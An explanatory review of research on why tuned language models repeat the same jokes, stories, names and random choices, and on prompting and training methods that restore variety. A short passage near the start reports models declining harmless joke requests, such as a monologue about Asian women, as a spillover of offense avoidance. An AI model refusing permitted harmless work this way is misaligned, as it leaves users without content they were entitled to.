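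### Which risks models avoid

Models seem to avoid some subjects much more than others, and the evidence is strongest for humor about race, gender and other group identities. Models refused comedians' requests on these subjects in 2023, OpenAI prohibits demeaning jokes about them, and five newer models picked fewer cards about identity than people did. This avoidance can extend to harmless jokes, as with the monologue about Asian women. But smaller open models still produced many stereotypes when a joke's setup led toward one.

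The evidence on politics comes mainly from the card game. Models' use of sexual and crude humor depends more on permission. Some comedians couldn't get sexual material from chatbots in 2023, but most of the models in the card game readily chose it when the prompt allowed it. A plain request for a joke gives no such permission, so a model may keep to clean jokes even if it would tell sexual or crude ones when asked.

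There is no direct reason for safety training to discourage harmless new jokes, good or bad. A penalty for offensive output can help explain why chatbots rarely tell jokes about drunken foreigners, but not why ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 140 times.

Researchers could measure how much safety training adds to the repetition by collecting jokes from a base model and its tuned version, then removing the offensive ones from the base model's list. Suppose the base model's effective number of jokes was 80, or 60 without the offensive ones, and the tuned model's was 13. Avoiding offense would account for the drop from 80 to 60. The drop from 60 to 13 would need another explanation, unless the tuned model had also stopped telling harmless jokes that resemble offensive ones.

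## Getting varied jokes from a tuned model

A different prompt might get other jokes from a tuned model if tuning only made one joke the most likely answer to "Tell me a joke", but no prompt would recover jokes that tuning had erased. Trying to fix the repetition is therefore also a way to test what tuning does. The forum author who asked three chatbots for five more jokes each found that they could tell others. Researchers have since tried several ways to get those other jokes.

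### Why a list is more varied

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. The full prompt also tells the model to sample at random from all possible answers, or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 10 percent. The method needs no further training, so anyone can use it with any chatbot.

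The argument for requesting several jokes with their probabilities starts from a completely collapsed model, which always gives the most likely answer to a prompt. A prompt for one joke gets the base model's most likely joke. A prompt for five gets the most likely list, and lists of jokes rarely contain the same joke twice. If the prompt also requests probabilities, Zhang and colleagues expect the answer to resemble the whole distribution of jokes that the base model learned from its training text.

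They checked the last step with US states. The probabilities in Claude 4 Sonnet's answers, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' shares in the RedPajama text collection, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (zero is a perfect match). The model may simply have learned which states people mention most. Nobody has made the same comparison for jokes.

A plain list increases variety even if this theory is wrong. Suppose software always gets k different jokes in a list and shows the user one of them at random. No joke can then reach the user more than 1/k of the time. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the jokes' shares, it follows that

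q₁² + q₂² + ... ≤ (1/k) × (q₁ + q₂ + ...) = 1/k

The effective number of jokes is one divided by the sum on the left, so it is at least k. With a list of five, the effective number is at least five, even if the model writes the same list every time. The software has to choose from the list at random, because if the atoms joke always comes first and the software shows only the first joke, the user sees the atoms joke every time.

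### The dad-joke experiment

Zhang and colleagues took 100 topics, such as an octopus, from a Reddit forum for dad jokes, which are wholesome puns. They collected 30 jokes on each topic from each of ten models, using several kinds of prompt. The list prompts asked for five jokes at a time, so the 30 jokes came from six lists. Variety is the average distance between the jokes' embeddings, and overlap measures shared wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of each joke. The table shows averages over the ten models, calculated from each model's results in the paper's appendix. All scores are out of 100.

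| Request | Variety | Overlap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joke | 30.0 | 53.5 | 84.0 |
| One joke, after thinking step by step | 39.9 | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| Another joke, in the same chat | 57.6 | 21.6 | 84.2 |
| List of five | 57.5 | 17.6 | 83.9 |
| Five with probabilities | 62.5 | 15.4 | 82.8 |

Asking for a plain list of jokes provides about 85 percent of the increase in variety. Asking for one more joke in the same chat works equally well, presumably because the earlier jokes are in the model's context. Adding probabilities increases variety a little more but slightly lowers quality.

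The embedding scores can't show how many different jokes a model told. If a model wrote the same five jokes in all six lists, 75 of the 435 possible pairs would be identical, but its variety score would still be about 83 percent of the score for 30 different jokes. The overlap scores rule out this extreme case for most models. The identical pairs alone would produce an overlap of 17, which would account for almost all of those models' measured overlap, even though different jokes about an octopus would also share some words.

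People also found the jokes from both list methods more varied. Thirty paid annotators rated pairs of jokes by Qwen3-235B, an open model, on ten topics, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, so the plain list achieved 93 percent of verbalized sampling's gain over direct requests. Each average covers 30 pairs, so the difference between the two list methods would have disappeared if annotators had rated three of the plain-list pairs one step higher.

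In the paper's samples, repeatedly asking directly for a joke about drinking produced five versions of the atoms joke set in a bar. Verbalized sampling produced five unrelated jokes, including old ones about a ghost who can't get a drink because the bar doesn't serve spirits and about losing three days on a whiskey diet. A model can therefore become much more varied by telling a wider range of familiar jokes, without inventing any.

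Others were new but didn't work. In one, Snow White left her prince because he was "always taking her for Grunted", apparently a failed pun on "granted".

Average quality barely changed, but the effect differed between models. With verbalized sampling, the score rose from 77.8 to 83.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fell from 84.3 to 76.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. These scores come from a single LLM judge, and such judges are unreliable on humor. The judge scored jokes one at a time, so telling the same good joke 30 times did not lower a model's score. The human annotators were not asked which jokes were funnier.

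### Whether the probabilities help

A later study found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, mainly studied how to choose the best model for each open-ended request, but an appendix compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for every answer the model can think of. They measured variety and quality together:

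coverage = total quality of the distinct answers / highest total possible for that many answers

An answer that repeats an earlier one doesn't increase coverage. The researchers used 92 prompts from NoveltyBench, including "Tell me a funny joke", and collected 50 answers to each. GPT-4o's coverage was 11.0 percent when they asked only for all answers and 8.7 percent when they also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 10.0 and 9.2 percent.

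They also tried the wording that Zhang and colleagues recommend, with and without the probabilities. GPT-4o scored 7.3 percent both ways, and Llama scored 9.1 percent with the probabilities and 8.9 percent without. The paper gives no separate result for jokes, but its findings fit the dad-joke experiment, in which most of the benefit came from asking for several answers.

Asking for a long list can lower the quality of the answers. On a larger set of real user requests, Liu and colleagues compared asking for 50 answers one at a time with asking for all 50 at once. For a randomly chosen model, the number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers became worse further down the list. A reward model scored quality, so part of the decline could reflect a bias toward familiar answers. Answers in long lists were also shorter, which may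 have lowered their scores.

Using different models for different requests can also help. The study compared 18 open models and found that none was best for every request. The best single model reached 23.8 percent coverage on the user requests and 47.0 percent on the NoveltyBench prompts. Picking the best model for each request raised coverage to 33.0 and 59.6 percent, but the researchers had to collect and score every model's answers to identify it. A program trained to predict the best model before seeing any answers reached 26.3 percent on the user requests. Splitting the answers between the two best models overall gave 25.6 and 45.6 percent.

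### Changing how software picks tokens

Temperature changes the odds at every token, although only a few tokens determine which joke the model tells. Suppose a model starts one joke 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. At each of the fifteen tokens that follow, it has a 99 percent chance of producing the right token and a 1 percent chance of producing a single wrong one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the rarer joke's share to 19 percent, but it also lowers the chance of finishing either joke word for word from 86 to about 50 percent.

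Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this damage by discarding any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction at one tenth, it removes the wrong tokens in this example even at temperature 1.5 and keeps both openings, so every joke stays intact. But it also removes any joke opening that falls below the cutoff, so it protects the variety that temperature adds without creating more.

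These studies did not test either method on jokes. Zhang and colleagues tried both on poems, varying the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling gave a better combination of variety and judged quality than direct requests did, and combining it with temperature or min-p improved the results further. For stories, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the temperature of an ordinary SFT model lowered quality and, after a certain point, added no variety.

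### Random strings and random subjects

Another approach is to keep the model's preferences from determining which joke it tells. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes prompting a model to write a random string of characters and then use it to work out its answer. For jokes, the model could list ten jokes, convert the string's characters to numbers, add them up, and use the last digit of the sum to pick one.

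This can work even if the model is bad at being random. Suppose it has to choose between two jokes by whether the sum of ten digits is odd or even, and it writes an odd digit 70 percent of the time. If the digits are independent, the chance of an even sum is

(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.7)¹⁰) / 2 = 50.005 percent

A strong bias in each digit almost disappears in the sum, as long as the digits vary independently. If the model writes the same string every time, it will keep telling the same joke.

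Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 the method comes close to real random sampling on tasks like flipping a coin. It also reports that the method beat other approaches in all six categories of NoveltyBench without losing quality, but it gives no result for jokes alone. A random string makes the choice among the listed jokes fairer, but the model still decides which jokes to list.

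Software can also supply the randomness by putting a random word or subject in the prompt. This changes the joke's subject, but the pun may stay the same. In the dad-joke experiment, every prompt named a topic, and direct requests on the same topic still produced very similar jokes. The drinking example shows that a model can even attach a new subject to the atoms joke. Holtzman and West's different secret words mostly led to that joke too, although a secret word is a weaker cue than a required subject.

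An unusual subject can also make the joke worse. ChatGPT's joke about a cat and a snowflake, for example, came from a request for a joke on a particular subject. None of these studies compared how funny jokes were with and without a random subject.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the study with the séance jokes, tries to prevent repetition during training. Its method, called TOFU, makes two changes to ordinary SFT. The first weights each token in the examples by how much the model still has to learn. At the paper's chosen setting, a token with current probability p gets the weight

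g(p) = (1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² × log p

A token to which the model assigns 10 percent probability gets a weight of 1.29, and one at 99 percent gets 0.000004. Once the model has learned the atoms joke, more copies of it in the examples have almost no effect, and training concentrates on rarer material.

The second change keeps the model from becoming too certain. During training, TOFU sharpens the model's probabilities to a temperature of 0.8 before comparing them with the examples. When people use the model at temperature 1, its probabilities are flatter than the sharpened ones used in training. For example, if a token with a single alternative has a probability of 99 percent after sharpening, its probability at temperature 1 is 97.5 percent.

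The paper prints sample jokes from the same 12-billion-parameter Mistral model after each kind of training. Counting only the first joke in each answer, the séance joke appears twice among the TOFU version's eleven printed jokes, and no other joke repeats. So 1 of the 55 possible pairs matches, compared with 1 in 5 pairs after ordinary SFT.

But several of the new jokes make no sense. In one, firefighters fight because they have nine lives. In another, a baby corn asks for its "Popperma", which looks like a failed version of "popcorn". Flatter probabilities may be partly responsible. If the probability of each token in a fifteen-token joke falls from 99 to 97.5 percent, the chance of reproducing the joke word for word falls from 86 to about 68 percent.

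Across NoveltyBench, TOFU raised the number of distinct answers out of ten from 6.6 to 8.2 for this model, and the quality score hardly changed (4.3 and 4.4). There are too few jokes to show that humor is an exception, but an overall quality score can easily hide broken punchlines.

Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. They trained small models on text in which short tags, such as a topic or location, precede each passage. During SFT, the models learned to write answers that fit the tags. The researchers excluded nearly all the tags from the training signal, so the models should keep choosing tags as they did before SFT. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a story to match.

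On a measure of how much stories differed in features such as setting and genre, the largest model scored 8.56 before tuning, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags. Tagging prevented about 85 percent of the loss of variety. At similar levels of quality, as rated by an LLM judge, the tagged models' stories were more varied than those from models given ordinary SFT.

The researchers did not report a separate test on jokes or test whether the benefit survives later preference tuning. A developer also can't easily add the method to an existing chatbot, because it worked poorly when the original training text had no tags. For jokes, the tags would have to describe more than the subject. A model that picks "atoms" less often will tell fewer atoms jokes, but it may still tell mostly one joke about each of the other subjects.

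### Rewarding rare answers

Preference tuning itself can encourage variety. One way is to sample several answers to the same request, then choose a rare but high-scoring answer as the preferred one and a common but low-scoring answer as the rejected one. Another is to add a bonus for rarity to the reward:

r_new(y) = r(y) − λ × log p_start(y)

Here p_start(y) is the answer's probability before preference tuning and λ is the weight of the bonus. Putting this into the exact solution for tuning gives

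p_tuned(y) ∝ p_start(y)^(1 − λ/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

This is the reverse of typicality bias, which makes the power greater than 1. If λ equals β, the power is zero, and equally good jokes become equally common, however rare they were at first. But nonsense is also rare at first, so the quality score has to keep it out, and reward models don't reliably distinguish a surprising joke from a meaningless one. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded varied output.

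*Creative Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper that tests its models on NoveltyBench, adds creativity scores to preference tuning. The best evidence on humor comes from the *New Yorker* caption study, in which DPO on many different human captions made a model's captions better and more varied without explicitly rewarding variety. A broad set of good jokes may therefore matter as much as a special training objective.

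### Whether prompting is enough

Researchers disagree about whether fixing mode collapse requires retraining the model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their work on Olmo 3 that changes at inference, when the model is already in use, can't solve the problem alone. Schaeffer and colleagues, in their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, find that prompting reliably raises measured diversity.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a change at inference. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think model's written reasoning, which barely affected the variety of its stories. Asking for a list is a different kind of change because the answers depend on one another, so a joke that would almost never come first can still come third. A model can give the atoms joke a 90 percent probability after "Tell me a joke" and still write five different jokes when asked for five.

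The two sides also use different standards. Prompting can make a tuned model much more varied than it was and still leave it less varied than its base model. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once made Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters more varied, but not as varied as their base models. In Zhang and colleagues' poem experiment, Tulu 3 after DPO kept about 24 percent of the base model's variety with direct requests and about 67 percent with verbalized sampling. Some of a base model's extra variety comes from answers that don't do the task, so recovering all of it may not be desirable.

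The success of plain lists is good evidence that tuning has not erased most of the alternative jokes, but it doesn't show why one joke comes first. A list would help whether the cause was typicality bias, narrow SFT examples, optimization or the frequency of stock jokes in the original training text. The success of verbalized sampling is therefore weak support for the typicality bias theory that led to it.

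A more direct test would start with jokes that a base model tells and its tuned version doesn't. Researchers could give the tuned model only the setups and see whether it supplies the original punchlines. If it did, the jokes would still be in the model, and prompting might elicit them. If it failed on jokes that the base model could complete, tuning would have made the model lose them.

### Whether more varied jokes are funnier

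The evidence so far shows that prompting can make jokes much more varied without much change in an LLM judge's scores, but not that people find the varied jokes funnier. A varied set could amuse people more even if it scored slightly lower, because the judge's scores don't account for jokes becoming less funny when repeated.

Boylan's students found a pun about 30 percent less amusing on the fifth reading than on the first. A new pun could therefore be about 30 percent less funny than the old one was at first and still amuse a listener as much as hearing the old one a fifth time. Switching from direct requests to verbalized sampling lowered judged quality by less than 2 percent. If the drop were anywhere near that small for human listeners, people who often ask for jokes would be better off with variety.

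Someone who asks only once gains less from variety. They may prefer one reliable joke to a random pick from a list that includes Snow White and "Grunted", unless they already know the reliable one.

Generating varied candidates can also lead to a better single joke if a good judge picks among them, as the preference model did in Tikhonov and Ivanov's SemEval system. The extra candidates are less useful with a poor judge, and one that favors familiar jokes could pick the atoms joke every time.

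## Whether jokes are typical of open-ended writing

Few people depend on a chatbot for jokes, so repetition matters more if it also affects answers to other requests. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 37,000 short requests to GPT-4 and found that roughly 70 percent had more than one good answer. Of those, 58 percent asked for creative content and 15 percent for ideas. Jokes differ from most of these requests in ways that could make repetition stronger or easier to notice.

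### What makes jokes a special case

Jokes are short, and the first few words of a stock joke mostly settle the rest, so choosing one is close to a single decision. A story involves many decisions. Suppose two stories have a 30 percent chance of matching on each of three independent choices: the main character's name, job and home. All three would match in only 2.7 percent of pairs, but at least one would match in 66 percent. Repetition in stories should therefore appear mostly as recurring details. People also repeat one another in very short answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many would complete the phrase "as busy as a" the same way.

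Many jokes are also about equally good, so a slight preference or a small error in the reward model can decide which one wins. This isn't unique to jokes. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of open-ended answers, and the raters often disagreed about which was better.

Stock jokes appear all over the web in nearly the same words, but few stories do. If memorized text were the main cause of repetition, models' stories should be much more varied than their jokes.

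Finally, jokes may seem more repetitive than stories partly because people notice the repeats. A repeated pun is easy to recognize even in new wording, but two stories can share a plot without sharing a sentence, and readers may not agree that they match. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. The raters agreed 99 percent of the time on factual questions with one right answer, but only 74 percent of the time on creative writing.

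### Stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* examines 20,000 stories, 5,000 each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers asked each model for a story and gave no further instructions. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5 percent. Claude titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88 percent of the stories, but the researchers picked those words because they were so common in these stories, which makes that figure look somewhat more striking than it is.

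Models also overuse the name Elias in their stories, though it is not a stock choice like the atoms joke. The name occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels, a difference of about 900 times. It is also rare in the web text that Olmo 3 was trained on. Since a model can overuse a name that is rare in its original training text, the popularity of stock jokes on the web may not be needed to explain why models repeat them.

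The favorite words were uncommon even in Olmo's later training, where only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3 percent of the stories used for SFT to 8 percent for DPO and 11 percent for reinforcement learning. This rise is consistent with preference tuning as a cause, but the researchers counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair, so we don't know whether lighthouse stories were preferred more often than they were rejected.

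D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by models and people. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with two human stories, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. The human stories were 200 to 300 words long, and people posted the two for each prompt within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Judges then saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

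People judged 100 of these sets, two to a set, and agreed 86 percent of the time. When the first story came from a model, they picked a story by a different model over a human one 91 percent of the time. For the other 53,000 or so comparisons, D K and Hatzel used an automated method that matched the human judgments 82 percent of the time.

For most of the larger models, the method picked a second story by the same model 80 to 90 percent of the time. It did so 74 percent of the time for Kimi K2.5 and 63 percent for a small Olmo 3 model after SFT, the lowest of the ten. When the first story and one of the two options were by people, it picked the human option only 31 percent of the time, meaning that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

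D K and Hatzel's explanation is that models write something like an average story. If people's stories were points spread evenly around a circle, with a model's story at the center, each point would be closer to the center than to two thirds of the other points. Models' stories can therefore resemble many human stories while varying much less than human stories do.

These percentages don't measure how many different stories a model writes, because judges only said which of two stories was closer. The human stories also had at least 100 upvotes, and readers may upvote unusual ones. The study can't show how much narrowing came from SFT, since D K and Hatzel left out the Olmo base model because its stories weren't coherent. Karouzos and colleagues included it and found that its stories were much more varied than the finished models'.

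D K and Hatzel also showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but models' stories were still much closer to one another than to people's. In the dad-joke experiment, asking for another joke in the same chat had nearly doubled the variety score. The two results may not conflict, because models' stories could become much more varied and still be closer to one another than to human ones.

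### Character names

Names allow a more direct comparison with jokes because they are easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined stories that 20 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German, with each story built around five given pictures or words. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories had, on average, a 7.3 percent chance of sharing a name, almost the same as the 7.7 percent chance that two of ChatGPT's jokes matched in 2023.

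The rate differed widely between models, at 3.8 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which correspond to effective numbers of about 26 and 5 names. Repetition was strongest in English. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the 50 most common names in all four languages, but the lists otherwise overlapped very little. Pooling the languages therefore makes each model look more varied than it would to someone reading in only one language.

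The popularity of real names doesn't fully explain the models' choices. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French birth registry, but it made up 16.6 percent of characters and 0.7 percent of births. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names was in the registry's top five.

Telling each model not to use its 20 favorite names reduced the chance of a match to about 1.6 percent, but most of the remaining matches came from new favorites, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. The models also invented more names. In English, the share of characters whose names appeared in a US registry fell from 52 to 20 percent. Banning the atoms joke might similarly cause another stock joke to take its place and more of the new jokes to fail.

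A different method worked better. The model proposed five sets of names for each story, and software rejected names that had come up too often in earlier stories. The chance of a match fell to 0.4 percent, and 44 percent of the English names were still in the registry. A developer could try this with jokes, but the software would have to recognize the same pun in different words.

### Arbitrary choices

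When someone asks for a random shape or the result of a coin toss, every option is equally good, so a model's preference for one can't reflect quality. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models 200 such choices, half of them with images. They repeated each request 50 times at temperature 1, with written reasoning turned off. The table shows how often each model gave its more common answer when asked to toss a coin.

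| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |

A fair coin lands on the same side at least 33 times out of 50 only about 3 percent of the time. The models favored one side at least that heavily in 21 of the 28 cases. But the same model could be close to fair in one language and almost completely predictable in another.

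The choice of shape also depended on the language. Claude always picked a triangle in English but favored a different shape in French. Kimi picked a green star in all 50 Chinese trials and in 38 of the English ones. If jokes follow this pattern, a model that repeats its jokes in English may repeat them more or less often in another language.

Zheng and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning caused these preferences. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favored 7, and by the researchers' measure their answers were usually at least ten times as far from an even spread as the base models'. Conjecture's 2023 follow-up found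 no consistent effect of this kind in OpenAI's older models.

The base models' most common answer was also 7, though by a much smaller margin. Tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference, as the typicality bias theory predicts for the atoms joke. But people also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number, so both the original training text and the raters could have contributed.

Asking for ten numbers at once made every model's answers more evenly distributed, much as asking for a list makes jokes more varied. Three of the four tuned versions of the larger model then gave more evenly distributed answers than its base model. The tuned models' lists still weren't random, because they most often had no repeated numbers, while a random list of ten usually has about three repeats.

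### When repetition is a fault

Some requests, such as factual questions with only one correct answer, should get the same answer every time. Jain and colleagues found that models given general instructions to vary their answers gave about two different answers to such questions in five tries. They recommend first identifying the kind of request and then asking for the kind of variety that suits it, such as different methods for a math problem or different plots for a story. They consider it a clear failure when a model always tells a knock-knock joke.

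Repetition isn't a failure for everyone. A person who asks for one joke and has never heard the one about atoms loses nothing if a million others have heard it. People also retell a reliable joke for years, which works as long as the listeners are new.

The cost appears when the same person asks again. NoveltyBench has a score for this situation, which Sakana AI describes in its paper on random strings. It adds up the quality of a model's answers, counts repeats as zero, and gives each later answer 0.8 times the weight of the one before, because users run out of patience:

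score = Σᵢ 0.8^(i−1) × newᵢ × qualityᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. Suppose one model always tells the same joke, worth 5 points, and another tells a different joke each time, worth 3 points. After one request, the repetitive model scores 5 and the varied model scores 3. After two requests the scores are 5 and 5.4, and after five they are 5 and 10.1.

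Counting repeats as zero may undervalue them. Boylan's students still got about 70 percent of the original amusement from a pun on the fifth reading. If every repeat were worth 70 percent of the first telling, the repetitive model would score 13.3 after five requests and outscore the varied model. In this example, the varied model wins only if a repeat is worth less than about 43 percent of the first telling. It seems likely that a repeat is worth that little to someone who has just asked for another joke, which Boylan's students had not.

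A different problem arises when many people get the same answer. Each of them may be satisfied, yet the jokes they pass on to one another become less varied. The best evidence of this comes from essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Moon et al., 2026) analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings didn't remove the difference.

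Repetition probably does the most harm to writers who want new material. A comedian can't use a joke the audience already knows. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in models' answers, cites a study in which essays people wrote with tuned models varied less in content than those written with base models. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most research on writing with AI has looked at people who stay in charge and use the model for suggestions. Someone who only edits a model's draft makes fewer of the choices, so the loss of variety could be larger.

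### Whether people prefer the tuned answers

A defender of preference tuning can reply that better writing may justify the lost variety, since people often prefer a tuned model's answers to a base model's. An LLM judge's strong preference for the finished Olmo 3 model's stories over the base model's supports this argument.

West and Potts tested the reply with online raters, using four-line poems by the larger Llama base model and two of its tuned versions. They used five poems per model on each of four topics. The raters compared pairs of poems on the same topic, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately, for a total of 720 comparisons.

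| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, but raters usually preferred another. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would make poems more pleasant but do little to reward originality. There were only four topics, though, so one or two different winners would change the results.

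The reply is strong for someone who wants a single good answer, and few people would accept a base model's failed answers for the sake of variety. But raters in these comparisons saw individual answers, so they couldn't get tired of a model that kept giving the same one. Their choices are much better evidence of which poem or story people prefer than of which model they would rather use every day.

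A tuned model can also give more varied answers without becoming as incoherent as a base model. When Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the kind of variety that suited each request, its answers became more varied with almost no loss of quality, as rated by LLM judges using a checklist for each request. The tradeoff between quality and variety looked much larger when a general-purpose reward model scored the answers and the researchers measured variety by vocabulary. Part of the apparent tradeoff may therefore come from how researchers measure quality and variety.

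A fairer test would give people a week of jokes from each of two systems, one that repeats its best jokes and one that varies them, and ask which system they want to keep. If most people chose the repetitive one, the case against it would depend on its effects on writers and on the range of jokes the public as a whole hears.
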